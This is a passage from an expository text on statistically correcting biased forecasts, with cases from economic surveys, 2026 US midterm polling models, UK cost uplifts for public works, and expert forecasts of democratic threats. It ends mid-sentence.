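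If two unbiased forecasters, A and B, have independent errors with variances of 4 and 5, the ideal weight on A is 5/9, which gives a combined mean squared error of 2.22. Equal weights give 2.25, so knowing the variances exactly would reduce the error by only about 1 percent. If the variances are instead estimated from n past errors for each forecaster, and the errors are normally distributed, noise in the weights adds roughly 2.2/n to the mean squared error. With ten past errors the total is about 2.4, which is worse than the plain average, and the estimated weights break even only after about 80 quarters, or twenty years. Weighting helps more when the forecasters differ more in accuracy. If B's variance were 8, the ideal weights would reduce the mean squared error by 11 percent, and the estimated weights would break even after about seven quarters.

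Members of a survey read the same news, so their errors are correlated, which makes the weights more sensitive to estimation error. If the errors of A and B have a correlation of 0.8, the ideal weight on A is 0.77. At 0.9 it is 1.03, and B's weight turns negative. A short record cannot reliably distinguish those two correlations. *Forecast Selection for Combination with Integer Programming* (Yang, 2017) summarises a theoretical analysis by Claeskens and colleagues, who also concluded that estimating weights can add substantially to the variance of the combined forecast, and that the effect is likely to be larger when the weights depend on estimated covariances.

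Optimizing the weights on forecasts may gain little over a plain average, even in the example that launched the field. Bates and Granger combined two forecasts of airline passenger miles for the twelve months of 1953. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) reprints the errors. The two forecasts had mean squared errors of 196 and 188, and their plain average had 150.0. The best fixed weights in hindsight, 0.475 and 0.525, give 149.9.

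### Correcting the average or correcting each member

Averaging the forecasts before correcting them requires far fewer estimates than correcting each member separately. Liu and Vasnev tested separate correction on unemployment forecasts from the US survey for 2000 to 2019. They kept six members who had replied in at least 70 of the 80 quarters and filled the remaining gaps with those members' earlier forecasts. Correcting each member separately and then averaging gave a mean squared error 21 percent larger than that of the plain average. These six had unusually full records, so separate correction would probably do worse for the rest of the survey.

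Subtracting half of the average's own last error, by contrast, cut the mean squared error by 49 percent. Fedyk's correction for company earnings uses the same idea, but here the last error is not yet known when members forecast the next quarter, because the statistical agency has not published the outcome for the current one. Liu and Vasnev therefore repeated the exercise, once with an estimate of that error based on the survey's own forecast for the current quarter and once with the most recent known error. The table gives the typical error relative to the plain average after subtracting half of each, for forecasts one quarter ahead from 1969 to 2025 (from 1981 for consumer prices), leaving out 2020 to 2022.

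| Variable | Last error, as if known | Last error, estimated | Last published error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.06 |
| Real GDP | 0.85 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| Industrial production | 0.85 | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Consumer prices | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.15 |

The delay turns a gain of about 15 percent for three of the four variables into a loss for all four. Choosing the best fraction of the published error with hindsight would have gained 1 percent for unemployment and almost nothing for the others. The delay affects an offset averaged over 30 quarters much less, because one missing error hardly changes the average.

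### Later tests in the United States and the euro area

Capistrán and Timmermann had to make many choices by judgement, such as how long a record a member needs before receiving an individual weight. Hoornweg and Franses asked whether better choices would have beaten the plain average. They wrote an algorithm that used only past data to choose the number of members to include, the length of record, the degree of shrinkage and the starting date, among other things. They tested it on nominal GDP and the GDP price index, which was one of the few variables for which Capistrán and Timmermann had found clear gains. For each variable, they compared forecasts for the current quarter and each of the next four. The typical error was 2 to 5 percent larger with the algorithm's weights than with the plain average in nine of the ten cases. It was 2 percent smaller for the price index one quarter ahead.

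They also found that the bias in the price forecasts had changed direction. The average forecast was too low from 1968 to early 1981 and too high from then until 2011. Capistrán and Timmermann's data begin in 1979 in the earlier version and in 1981 in the later one, so nearly all of their inflation record comes from the period when forecasts were too high, which favours a constant offset. A user who fitted the correction in 1981 to all the earlier forecasts would have raised later forecasts that were already too high.

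The most recent test on the euro-area survey, *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (Johnson, Luciani and colleagues, 2026), found more room for improvement. It forecast inflation a year ahead over 57 quarters using forecasts from 16 members. Weighting members by past error made the typical error 13 percent larger than the plain average's, and two simple ways of filling in missing forecasts made it 3 and 5 percent larger. The paper's Bayesian model made it 7 to 8 percent smaller. This model treats an absent member's forecast as unknown and infers it from the members who replied. When a member drops out, their weight moves to members whose forecasts usually resemble theirs, or to the intercept if there are none. Most of the improvement came during the pandemic and the inflation surge that followed, and in calmer years the methods performed about equally.

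### Whose bias the correction removes

The intercept and slope are estimated from past replies but applied to current ones, which may come from different members. Suppose half of the past replies came from members who overshoot by 1 point and half from members with no bias, so the correction subtracts 0.5 points. If the overshooting members send only a quarter of the next replies, the average forecast is 0.25 points too high before correction and 0.25 points too low after it. If their share is smaller still, the corrected average is further off than the uncorrected one.

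Random turnover matters much less than systematic changes in membership, such as when a survey recruits more bank economists or one school of forecasters loses interest. If members' biases have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average bias of randomly chosen groups has a standard deviation of only about 0.08 for groups of 38 and 0.17 for groups of nine. Standing panels on AI also face the risk of systematic change.

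Evidence on which forecasters leave is mixed. In the US survey, Capistrán and Timmermann found that long-standing members were less likely to quit, but that poor accuracy hardly predicted departure. In the euro-area survey, Johnson and colleagues found that members who replied more often had smaller errors. Neither test measured the direction of the errors, so turnover could change the average bias even if it did not change average accuracy.

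The best slope also depends on how many people reply. In the noisy-signal example with v = 4, it is 0.69 with nine replies and 0.95 with 82, the smallest and largest numbers in the US survey. A single fitted slope would shrink the average too little in quarters with few replies and too much in quarters with many.

For an individual member, the survey's intercept is at most a class offset. It may suit a newcomer with no record, but it would lower the forecasts of a member who already forecasts below the rest. To tell whether a change in the survey's bias comes from turnover, a user can compare errors before and after the change among members who replied in both periods. If their average error shifted as much as the survey's did, turnover does not explain the change.

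## Pollsters and partisan sponsors in the 2026 US midterms

Pollsters' errors become known only on election day, rather than every quarter as stock analysts' do, so forecasters who want to correct a poll during the campaign compare it with other polls of the same race. Two models of the US congressional elections of 3 November 2026 did this, and their makers described the methods that August. The data journalist G. Elliott Morris built one for the polling site FiftyPlusOne. The other, FLIPR, comes from Silver Bulletin, the newsletter of the forecaster Nate Silver.

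The forecasts are of the margin, which is the Democratic share of the vote minus the Republican share. D+7 is a Democratic lead of seven points, and R+3 is a Republican lead of three. A positive error means the polls were too favourable to Democrats. When one point of support moves from one party to the other, the margin changes by two points.

### House effects

A house effect is a polling firm's persistent lean relative to other polls of the same races. Firms differ in how they reach people, weight the answers and decide who is likely to vote, and some of these choices favour one party in everything the firm publishes. FiftyPlusOne puts the usual lean at 1 to 4 points and, in a July 2026 post, mentions leans of up to 6 or 7 points on the margin.

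If every firm polled every race equally often, subtracting the leans would not change the averages, because the leans are measured from those same averages. But coverage is uneven, so without the correction, a race polled mostly by Republican-leaning firms would look better for the Republican than it is.

FiftyPlusOne first averages the last 90 days of polls in each race. It gives recent polls more weight and adjusts older ones for later movement in the generic ballot (the national question about which party people would vote for in the House). It then corrects each firm's polls as follows.

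1. Measure the firm's lean, which is its average distance from those first averages across every race it has polled in this election cycle.
2. Keep n/(n + 5) of the lean, where n is the firm's number of polls.
3. Blend in the firm's lean from earlier elections, halving the weight with each step back in time. This history gets at most about a fifth of the weight in House races and a tenth in Senate races.
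4. Measure how far the firm's lean in the race at hand differs from its cycle-wide lean, and add n/(n + 20) of the difference, where n now counts only polls of that race.
5. Subtract the total from the firm's polls of that race.

Two hypothetical firms each lean 4 points towards Democrats across the cycle and 7 points in one Senate race. In past cycles, each leaned 1 point towards Democrats. The first firm has published 5 polls, including 2 in this race, and the second has published 50, including 10 in this race. The table gives their lean in past cycles its maximum weight.

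| | Firm with 5 polls | Firm with 50 polls |
|---|---|---|
| Measured lean | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Share kept, n/(n + 5) | 50% | 91% |
| Lean kept | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| After blending in past cycles | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| Extra lean in this race | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Share kept, n/(n + 20) | 9% | 33% |
| Total offset | 2.2 | 4.4 |

If both firms find the Democrat ahead by 6, the model enters the first poll as D+3.8 and the second as D+1.6.

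The constants 5 and 20 correspond to k in the credibility formula, which is the noise variance divided by the variance of bias across sources. In a poll of 500 people, sampling error in the margin has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. With that much noise, 5 is the right constant if leans vary between firms with a standard deviation of 2 points, and 20 is right if a firm's lean varies between races with a standard deviation of 1 point. FiftyPlusOne chose the larger constant because it attributes house effects mostly to the firm rather than to the firm's polling of a particular race.

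FLIPR also pools a firm's polls, drawing on both the generic ballot and individual races. Pooling makes the record much longer than in the earlier cases, since a firm can publish 50 polls in one campaign. But there are no election results yet to compare those polls with. Their distances from the average give a precise measure of how the firm differs from its competitors, but can't show how far the competitors are from the voters.

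Because the average includes the firm's own polls, a firm that supplies a third of the weight in a race will appear to lean only two thirds as far from the others as it really does. A group of firms that lean the same way can hide their lean in the same manner. FiftyPlusOne limits this by dividing the weight of each poll by the square root of the number that the firm has recently published in the race, so that four polls from one firm count as two. *Will Republican Pollsters Try to Skew the Final Averages?* (Scher, 2026) reports that Republican-affiliated pollsters dominated the polling of some 2026 Senate races but had not skewed the averages by late October.

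### Polls that a campaign paid for

A campaign may publish a poll from a firm with no other polls that year, leaving almost no data for estimating the firm's lean. FiftyPlusOne and FLIPR therefore correct partisan polls as a group. FiftyPlusOne found that House and Senate polls from campaigns and partisan groups since 1998 overestimated support for their own side by about 2 points. It shifts such polls towards the other party and cuts their weight by about half. FLIPR starts from a prior that partisan polls are biased. Silver Bulletin estimates the historical average bias of partisan polls at about 4 points towards the sponsor's preferred candidate.

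Subtracting 2 points cancels the average bias of partisan polls, but sponsors differ, so their polls will still scatter more widely than independent ones. The lower weight accounts for this extra scatter. Half weight is right if the errors of partisan polls have twice the variance of other polls' errors.

A campaign can produce a bias of this size without rigging any polls, just by choosing which ones to release. If it commissions two unbiased polls of 500 people and publishes the one more favourable to its candidate, the published margin will be about 2.5 points too favourable on average. If it publishes the best of three, the average bias will be 3.8 points.

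The two models' figures might be the same estimate in different units, but FiftyPlusOne's July post suggests that its adjustment is half of FLIPR's. Suppose a Democratic campaign publishes a poll with its candidate ahead by 48 to 44. If FiftyPlusOne's "support" means vote share, and the opponent's share is too low by the same amount, the corrected poll is 46 to 46, which matches FLIPR's change of 4 points on the margin. The July post, however, describes the adjustment as a shift of one point towards the sponsor's opponent. Because the site corrects the two parties' shares separately, this probably means that one point comes off the sponsor's share and one goes onto the opponent's. The result is 47 to 45, a change of 2 points on the margin.

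The July wording is probably the better guide because it describes the operation itself, and if so, FLIPR's offset really is about twice as large. However, FiftyPlusOne could have revised its estimate between July and August. The two classes may also differ, since Silver Bulletin singles out expressly partisan polls and campaigns' internal polls, while FiftyPlusOne includes partisan groups in general, some of which may have less reason to flatter a particular candidate.

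The disagreement has a limited effect on an average. If a race has one independent poll showing a tie and one Republican campaign poll showing R+5, the plain average is R+2.5. When the campaign's poll gets half the weight of the independent poll, an offset of 2 points gives an average of R+1.0 and an offset of 4 points gives R+0.3.

Sponsor offsets and house effects can overlap. If a firm works only for Republican campaigns, its measured house effect already includes the sponsor's bias. A forecaster who uses both corrections has to measure the house effect after applying the sponsor offset, or they will correct the firm's polls twice for the same bias.

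### Race ratings and the national mood

Both models also use expert ratings from the Cook Political Report, Inside Elections and Sabato's Crystal Ball, which place each race on a scale from safe Democratic to safe Republican. The raters are good at judging which races are better for a party than others, but Silver Bulletin found that they tend to assume a politically neutral country until late in the campaign. In early August 2026, their ratings implied a national environment of about D+2, while FLIPR's estimate was about D+7.

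FLIPR keeps the raters' ordering of the races but replaces their view of the national environment with its own estimate. It converts each rating into a margin, calculates the national environment that each rater's margins imply, and shifts the margins to match its estimate. In August, the shift was 5 points toward Democrats. A toss-up, originally treated as a tie, became D+5, and a race at R+6 became R+1, so the gap between them remained 6 points.

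The shifted ratings make up about a sixth of the forecast in congressional races with polling. If polls and other indicators put the second race at R+2, blending in the shifted rating gives R+1.8, while the original rating would give R+2.7. The difference of 0.8 points is small for one race, but it would move every race in the same direction, so it matters much more for a forecast of Senate control. When Silver Bulletin audited its code in 2026, it found that some of the raters' assumption had still affected the forecast in earlier versions.

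FiftyPlusOne estimates its correction from past results instead. Over the last five midterms, seats that the raters called toss-ups 180 days before the election finished about 5 points in favour of the party out of power. The model moves ratings of competitive seats towards the national environment. This adjustment is largest early in the campaign and falls to zero by election day, as an offset for earnings forecasts might shrink when the announcement nears.

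FiftyPlusOne's approach relies on hundreds of rated seats, but they come from only five midterms, and seats in the same midterm share the same national swing. FLIPR needs no past results to set the size of the shift, but the shifted ratings can no longer reveal an error in its national estimate. If the country is at D+14 and FLIPR estimates D+7, the shifted ratings will also reflect D+7.

### The error that all polls share

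The same problem affects house effects. A poll's margin can be written as

poll = outcome + shared error + firm's lean + noise

where the shared error is the same for every firm. Subtract the average of all the polls in the race, and the outcome and the shared error both drop out. What is left is the firm's lean relative to the other firms, plus noise. If every firm in the country understates Democrats by 5 points, the measured house effects will be the same as if none did, however many polls the firms publish.

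Forecasters can measure the shared error only by comparing polls with election results, and there have been few elections. FiftyPlusOne tested its model on elections since 2006 and collected about 100,000 weekly forecast errors for individual seats. But when it fitted a distribution to those errors, it based the parameter that controls the risk of extreme misses on the number of elections, about ten.

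Polling errors in recent elections might still have seemed to justify a national offset. Political Wire's *Are Midterm Polls Underestimating Republicans?* (2026) quotes a Washington Post analysis in which polls were too favourable to Democrats by 3 points in 2016, 4.7 in 2020 and 2.9 in 2024. In the 2018 and 2022 midterms, the shared error was less than 1 point. If those two are counted as zero, the average error over the five elections was 2.1 points towards Democrats, with a standard error of 0.9. The squared bias was about five times the estimation variance, so the break-even condition for subtracting the 2.1 points was met.

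Both models treated the shared error as a source of uncertainty. Each ran 40,000 simulations of the election, each with a random national error that moved the races together towards either Democrats or Republicans. This widens the range of forecast outcomes to allow for a miss like the one in 2020, without assuming its direction.

### How far the polls and models missed

In 2026 the polls underestimated Democrats overall for the first time since 2012. Generic-ballot polls from the last three weeks of the campaign had Democrats ahead by about 9 points. Ten days after the election, Morris (2026) reported in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* that they were on course to win the national House vote by about 14. Across the generic ballot and individual races, Democrats beat their polling averages by 3.5 points, compared with a typical miss of 2.8 in either direction since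 1998.

| | Final forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| National House vote, polls | D+9 | about D+14 | −5 |
| Senate races, polling averages | | | −3.3 |
| House races, polling averages | | | −3.3 |
| Governor races, polling averages | | | −3.2 |
| Democratic Senate seats, FiftyPlusOne median | 53 | 56 | −3 |
| Democratic House seats, FiftyPlusOne median | about 240 | 255–260 | −15 to −20 |

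Democrats did better than their polls in 18 of 22 Senate races, by almost 10 points in Georgia and about 9 in Texas and North Carolina. In *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*, written for the Pew Research Center, Keeter (2026) compared three sets of polling averages with the results of 27 Senate and governor races. He found that the polls had the right direction but, here too, generally understated the Democrats' advantage. The averages Stevenson (2026) examined in *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* had the wrong candidate ahead in the Texas governor's race and the South Carolina Senate race.

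Sampling error cannot account for this. Kellner (2026), in *Where America's pollsters got the mid-terms wrong*, notes that a 5-point error on the margin is only 2.5 points on each party's share, just about within the margin of error of one poll. But he was looking at an average of more than 20 polls. If each poll has a standard deviation of 4.5 points on the margin, the standard deviation of their average is about 1 point.

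*Democrats win U.S. House, Senate in biggest incumbent-party defeat since Watergate* (Morris, 2026) is the source for FiftyPlusOne's seat forecasts in the table, and it notes that the Senate result was within the model's range of uncertainty. Silver Bulletin's final generic-ballot average was D+8.9, according to *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* (Rothschild, 2026), so it too was about 5 points short. FLIPR uses a likely-voter version of that average, which was about 1.5 points more Democratic in August, so its error may have been somewhat smaller.

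Both models did well at forecasting who would win. FiftyPlusOne gave Democrats a 98 percent chance of taking the House and 79 percent for the Senate, and FLIPR gave them 96 and 82 percent. Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, graded eight forecasters and the prediction markets on six measures and ranked Silver Bulletin first and his own site second. These results are compatible with a large directional bias. Democrats were far enough ahead that a model could underestimate them substantially and still be confident of the winner. The Brier score for control of a chamber also barely reflects the size of the error, because control is a single yes-or-no event.

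Because of the shared error, some house-effect corrections also made polls less accurate. AtlasIntel's final national poll was D+14.1, close to the eventual result but 5.2 points more Democratic than the Silver Bulletin average. If AtlasIntel had published five polls, all with that lean, the n/(n + 5) rule would have lowered the last one by 2.6 points, to D+11.5. The correction would have moved one of the most accurate national polls towards the other firms' error.

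Pollsters differed in accuracy in the closest Senate races. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, compared five pollsters' final surveys in up to six toss-ups and found average absolute errors of 2.1 points for The New York Times and Siena, 2.4 for AtlasIntel and 7.15 for Emerson. Every error of more than 5 points understated the Democrat. Setting reliability weights from this ranking would be risky, because firms with a Democratic house effect will look the most accurate in a year when all polls lean Republican and the least accurate in a year like 2020.

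### When pollsters correct themselves

One possible cause of the miss is that pollsters were correcting for earlier ones. They underestimated Donald Trump in three presidential elections in a row, and many have tried to compensate by weighting their samples by party or past vote. Rothschild cites a Pew finding that nearly 70 percent of national polls already did so in 2024. Weighting by past vote relies on people remembering, and admitting, how they voted. Suppose an electorate split evenly in 2024, and one voter in a hundred has since moved from Trump to the Democrats and now claims to have voted for Kamala Harris. The true margin is D+2, but a pollster who weights the sample until the recalled vote is even will find a tie.

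Before the election, Nuttycombe and Foley, in *Total Recall Bias*, estimated that this mechanism was probably making generic-ballot polls about 2 points too unfavourable to Democrats or, more cautiously, 1 point. That would explain less than half of the eventual miss. Morris attributes most of the miss to pollsters' models of who is likely to vote, especially those that rely heavily on whether people voted in the past. In his own September and October polls, which were weighted to the 2024 result, people who said they would definitely vote favoured Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the outcome. He concedes that this comparison can't rule out some kinds of non-response, such as Trump voters who had switched sides being less willing to answer polls.

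Either explanation makes past errors a poor guide to the next one. Many firms have redesigned their polls since the errors of 2016 and 2020, so a forecaster who subtracted those errors would be correcting for a fault that pollsters had already tried to fix. In 2026, the 2.1-point offset would have lowered the generic-ballot average from about D+9 to D+7 and increased its error from 5 points to 7.

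Adding the 3.5-point miss of 2026 to the five earlier elections reduces the average shared error from +2.1 to about +1.2. The squared bias is now slightly smaller than the estimation variance, so a national offset no longer meets the break-even condition for the next election.

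## Standard uplifts on the cost estimates of public works

Unlike a pollster, who publishes many polls in one campaign, a city may build only one metro, so its planners have no past errors from which to estimate an offset. They also have a reason to estimate low, because a cheap scheme is more likely to win funding. The UK government therefore applies a class offset, much as election models shift polls that a campaign paid for. Officials add a standard percentage, called an optimism-bias uplift, to the estimate from the project's promoter (the authority or company proposing it). They base this percentage on the cost overruns of finished projects of the same type.

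A cost overrun is the final cost minus the estimate, as a percentage of the estimate. An overrun is a negative error because the estimate was too low, so the correction raises the forecast. The uplift is also a percentage, so it multiplies the estimate. An uplift of 30 percent is equivalent to a fitted line with α = 0 and β = 1.3.

### From finished projects to an uplift

The method is called reference class forecasting, and the reference class is the set of finished projects. It builds on work from the 1970s by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people underestimate costs because they pay too little attention to how similar plans turned out. Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI applied it to British transport schemes in *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (2004).

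1. Choose a class of finished projects that is large enough to be informative but still resembles the new project.
2. Calculate each project's overrun by comparing its final cost with the estimate at the time of the decision to build, both in constant prices.
3. Sort the overruns and plot the share of projects that stayed within each level.
4. Choose an acceptable risk of overrun and read the uplift off the curve. If 80 percent of projects overran by no more than 57 percent, an uplift of 57 percent leaves a 20 percent risk.
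5. Add the uplift to the promoter's estimate.

| Class | Finished projects | Uplift for 50% risk | Uplift for 20% risk | Uplift for 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 | 15% | 32% | 45% |
| Rail | 46 | 40% | 57% | 68% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% | 55% | 83% |

Suppose a promoter estimates that a metro line will cost £300 million. A funder who accepts an even chance of overrun should plan for £420 million, and one who accepts a 20 percent risk should plan for £471 million. (The 2004 document prints £504 million for the second case, which is the result of the 68 percent uplift.)

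Flyvbjerg recommended the 50 percent column for funders with many projects, who can use savings on one to cover overruns on another. But such a funder needs the mean overrun, and a few very large overruns pull the mean above the median. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (Oxford Global Projects, 2020), prepared for the Department for Transport, used a bigger sample. Among its 355 rail projects, the median overrun was 19 percent and the mean 30 percent, even after the analysts left out the most extreme 5 percent at each end. On ten railways estimated at £300 million each, the median uplift would leave the funder about £330 million short of the expected total.

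A class offset for rail needs only a few finished projects. In the 2020 sample, 80 percent of projects overran by 60 percent or less. If overruns were bell-shaped, the gap between that figure and the median would imply a standard deviation of about 50 points. With a mean overrun of 30 percent, the break-even point is (50/30)², or about three projects. The long upper tail raises it, but even a standard deviation of 100 points would require only about eleven. Most of the uncertainty remains after the uplift, which, with a standard deviation of 50 points, reduces the typical miss from about 58 percent of the estimate to about 50.

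### Reducing the uplift as risks are managed

HM Treasury's first standard uplifts came from the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald, which in 2002 reviewed 50 public projects that each cost more than £40 million. The *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* turned the results into ranges of uplift for use where no better evidence exists. Capital cost uplifts are 3 to 44 percent for standard civil engineering, 6 to 66 percent for non-standard civil engineering, 4 to 51 percent for non-standard buildings, and 10 to 200 percent for equipment and development, which includes IT.

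The top of each range is the historical average, which Mott MacDonald expected to recur on projects with a poorly defined scope and no effective risk management. The bottom is for projects that manage their risks well. An appraiser starts at the top and reduces the uplift as the promoter deals with the causes of overruns. Flyvbjerg pointed out that Mott MacDonald had not published the distributions behind the ranges, so nobody could tell how likely an overrun remained after a given uplift. Many of Mott MacDonald's baselines were estimates from before the decision to build, which helps to explain why its averages were higher than Flyvbjerg's.

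The current edition of the UK government's *Green Book* (2026), the manual that departments must follow when they appraise spending, keeps the same approach. Appraisers must raise estimates of cost and duration and lower estimates of benefits. They should base the adjustment on their own organisation's average past errors, or on those of similar bodies, and use the Treasury's generic values only if they have no such evidence. As they identify specific risks and pay to prevent them, they reduce the uplift in proportion. If a project starts with an uplift of 66 percent and its managers prevent half the risk, appraisers cut the uplift to 33 percent and add the cost of prevention to the base estimate.

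Transport schemes have their own uplifts, which depend on how far planning has advanced. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (May 2024) sets the uplift for rail at 56 percent at the strategic outline stage, 33 percent at the outline business case and 30 percent at the full business case. These are the mean overruns from the 2020 report. The median overrun for rail was 19 percent at all three stages, but the risk of a very large overrun shrank as planning advanced, with the 80th percentile falling from 121 percent to 77 and then 60. The 80th percentiles for roads, bridges and buildings fell by almost exactly the same number of percentage points, which suggests that the analysts estimated the effect of the stage once, for several classes together.

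Flyvbjerg was stricter about reducing uplifts. He found no sign that overruns had declined in 70 years, and wanted lower uplifts only where audits of finished projects showed that estimates had improved. For a project under construction, he proposed reducing the uplift by the share of the budget already spent, a mechanical rule that leaves no room for optimistic judgement.

### Whether the corrected estimates were more accurate

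The best way to test an uplift is to derive it from some projects and apply it to others. In one of several studies reviewed by Oxford Global Projects, Bayram and Al-Jibouri derived uplifts from three quarters of a set of 420 building projects in Turkey and tested them on the remaining 105 or so. The uplifts brought the estimates closer to the final costs, though the size of the gain depended on the measure of error. The advantage was greatest for estimates made before the design stage. For later estimates, simple regression and a type of neural network did better.

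Batselier and Vanhoucke compared forecasting methods on 56 construction projects. Reference class forecasts were more accurate than both simulations based on managers' assumptions and projections from progress on site. The best results came from the narrowest class, which contained only projects by the same company.

Other results are less favourable. In a study of 44 Australian road projects, a mixture of reference class forecasting and conventional contingencies beat contingencies alone. The mixture was less accurate than risk-based estimation, which models each cost component from past data, although the samples compared differed considerably. On infrastructure projects in Saudi Arabia, a regression on the causes of past overruns beat reference class forecasting. Walczak and Majchrzak tried reference class forecasting on 65 projects at a chemical company and concluded that it suits only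 large projects that fall into uniform groups.

Oxford Global Projects concluded that reference class forecasting remains best practice, especially early in planning. The firm has an interest in that conclusion, since its database incorporates Flyvbjerg's, but it did report the unfavourable studies.

None of these studies tested the British uplifts in use. The closest evidence is a 2015 study of 2,050 projects by Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure. In a note on the study, the Department for Transport concluded that the uplifts and contingencies then in force had produced reasonably accurate estimates, which rose by only 7 percent on average from stage to stage. This suggests the correction removed most of the bias. However, individual estimates could still have been far too high or too low. About nine in ten of the projects also cost less than £7 million, so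 the result may not apply to a new metro line.

### The choice of class

Critics object that the choice of reference class largely determines the uplift. The median overrun for rail fell from 40 percent in the 2004 sample to 19 percent in the 2020 sample, which would lower the £420 million metro budget to £357 million. With a standard deviation of 50 points, the median of 46 projects has a standard error of about 9 points, so chance alone probably does not explain the 21-point fall. The analysts had mostly added more railways from more countries, and the larger sample reaches back to 1964, so the fall does not show that planners improved.

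Whether the uplift is based on British or international projects can matter even more. All six British bridges and tunnels in the 2020 data overran, by an average of 60 percent, compared with an average of 28 percent for all 117 projects in the class. To keep the risk of overrun to 20 percent, a bridge estimated at £300 million would need a budget of £621 million on the British figures and £486 million on the international ones.

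One response is to test whether British and international projects differ, and pool them if they don't. For bridges and tunnels the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), but a test with six British projects would detect only very large differences. Oxford Global Projects therefore also recommended using international data wherever there were fewer than 20 British projects. There were 202 British road projects, and three of the four tests reported for them showed a difference, so the Department uses British figures for roads. It uses international figures for rail.

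A cut-off at 20 discards the data from the six British bridges. The credibility formula would give those data some weight instead. With k = 14, for example, the weight would be 30 percent and the average uplift would be about 38 percent.

The data for any class of projects may also be unrepresentative. Flyvbjerg could include only projects with available cost records, and he suspected that managers with large overruns were less willing to supply them. He therefore concluded that his uplifts were probably too low.

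Critics also object that one percentage cannot suit every project in a class. In the Department for Transport's *Transport Appraisal Review* (2026), a panel judged uplifts to be "of little value" unless they accurately distinguish between projects, for example by geology or the permissions required. According to TransportXtra's *Rethink optimism bias, say actuaries* (2017), Britain's actuarial institute had already warned that such large allowances distort comparisons between projects.

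A standard uplift can distort the comparison between two railways that will each probably cost £130 million. If one promoter estimates £100 million and the other, more honestly, £130 million, a 30 percent uplift corrects the first estimate to £130 million but raises the second to £169 million, so the honest promoter's railway looks more expensive.

Defenders of standard uplifts can answer that adjusting for each project's details brings back the judgement that produced the bias. Flyvbjerg allowed an exception for promoters who could show that they had already included the risks, for instance by pointing to a higher cost per mile than on similar past projects. That would protect the honest promoter in the example, provided there are comparable projects. The panel proposed collecting better evidence on when and why estimates are wrong, which would allow narrower classes but take years.

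### Arguing the uplift down

Any rule that rewards good risk management gives promoters a reason to claim that they manage risk well. The Department therefore does not expect an uplift below the standard figure for the next stage of planning unless there is good evidence. For a rail scheme at the first stage, that figure would be 33 percent. The Department's example for roads is stricter and allows no reduction from the first-stage figure. Promoters can strengthen their case by having independent experts check the estimate, but the Department makes the final decision.

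A minimum uplift does not stop promoters from lowering the estimate to which it is applied. A promoter who wants a £130 million railway to appear to cost £100 million can submit an estimate of £77 million and let officials add 30 percent. This is a simple case of a source anticipating the correction, a problem that takes a more complex form in stock analysts' recommendations.

In principle the tactic would show up in the record, because the finished railway would enter the class with an overrun of 69 percent and raise the uplift for later projects. But large projects take many years to finish. The rail class behind the 2024 uplifts has no projects after 2011 and only 18 British ones, so it shows very little about how British promoters have responded to uplifts since 2004.

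Interviews by Flyvbjerg's team suggested that local authorities concentrated on getting schemes approved. They generally did not pay for overruns, and the government had never cancelled a major scheme because of an overrun once it had approved the business case. Flyvbjerg therefore also recommended changing the incentives, by making local authorities share the cost of overruns where possible and having independent reviewers check their estimates.

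### Spending the uplift

Flyvbjerg also warned that project managers tend to spend whatever budget is available. If the metro's managers know they have £420 million, they may have less reason to build it for £300 million.

That would also distort the data on overruns, which analysts now measure against the base estimate, without any allowance for risk. If the managers spend the whole £420 million, the database will show a 40 percent overrun for the metro. This would appear to confirm the uplift, even if tighter control would have kept the cost lower.

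To discourage overspending, government departments following the 2026 Green Book use the remaining uplift to decide how much to hold in reserve, and normally do not give that money to the project's managers. The Department for Transport applies its uplifts only when judging whether a scheme is worth its cost, and bases contingency budgets on an assessment of the project's own risks. This weakens the incentive to overspend but may not remove it, since managers who know that a reserve exists can still hope to draw on it.

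## Political scientists' forecasts of threats to democracy

Political scientists' forecasts of threats to American democracy have been too pessimistic, even though, unlike promoters of public works, who have a reason to estimate low, they gain little from bias in an anonymous survey. Bright Line Watch, an academic group that monitors US democracy, has asked them since 2018 how likely particular threats are. *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, by the Berkeley political scientist Andrew Little and the group, compares the answers from four surveys with what happened. Bright Line Watch has corrected its experts' forecasts ever since.

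The four surveys covered 82 events, of which 73 were clearly bad for democracy, such as deadly violence over an election result. By late 2024, 69 of the 73 had resolved, with an average of 254 expert forecasts each. The experts' average probability was about 45 percent, but only 22 percent of the events happened, so the forecasts were too high by an average of 23 percentage points.

Every group of experts overestimated the threats, but to different degrees. Scholars of American politics were the most accurate, though even they overestimated by almost 20 points. The most pessimistic experts were those who gave US democracy the lowest ratings, those outside the main subfields of political science, and those who had answered only one or two surveys.

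Little calls the bias pessimism, but the surveys included only nine events that were not clearly bad, too few to show whether experts overestimate bad events in particular or striking events in general. Some experts may just answer 50 percent when they have no idea, which is too high if most of the events are rare. One later question suggests that the experts are not pessimistic about everything. In Bright Line Watch's *Threats to democracy and academic freedom after Trump’s second first 100 days* (2025), their median forecast was that 29 journalists would face criminal charges before 2027, while forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction platform that offers prizes for accuracy, expected 53.

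The cause of the bias hardly matters when correcting forecasts of bad events, because pessimism and a habit of overestimating everything would both call for lowering them. It would matter a great deal for good events, because pessimism would call for raising the forecasts and a habit of overestimating everything would still call for lowering them.

### One curve for experts, another for their median

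Little first drew a calibration curve for individual forecasts. Forecasts below 10 percent averaged 5 percent, and those events happened 3 percent of the time. Events that experts gave a 40 to 50 percent chance happened less than a quarter of the time, and those given more than 90 percent happened 61 percent of the time. One obstacle to applying this curve to estimates of human extinction from AI is that it groups all forecasts below 10 percent together.

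The median forecast needs its own curve, and there are only 69 medians to draw it from. Little therefore fitted a smooth curve f to the logarithm of the odds:

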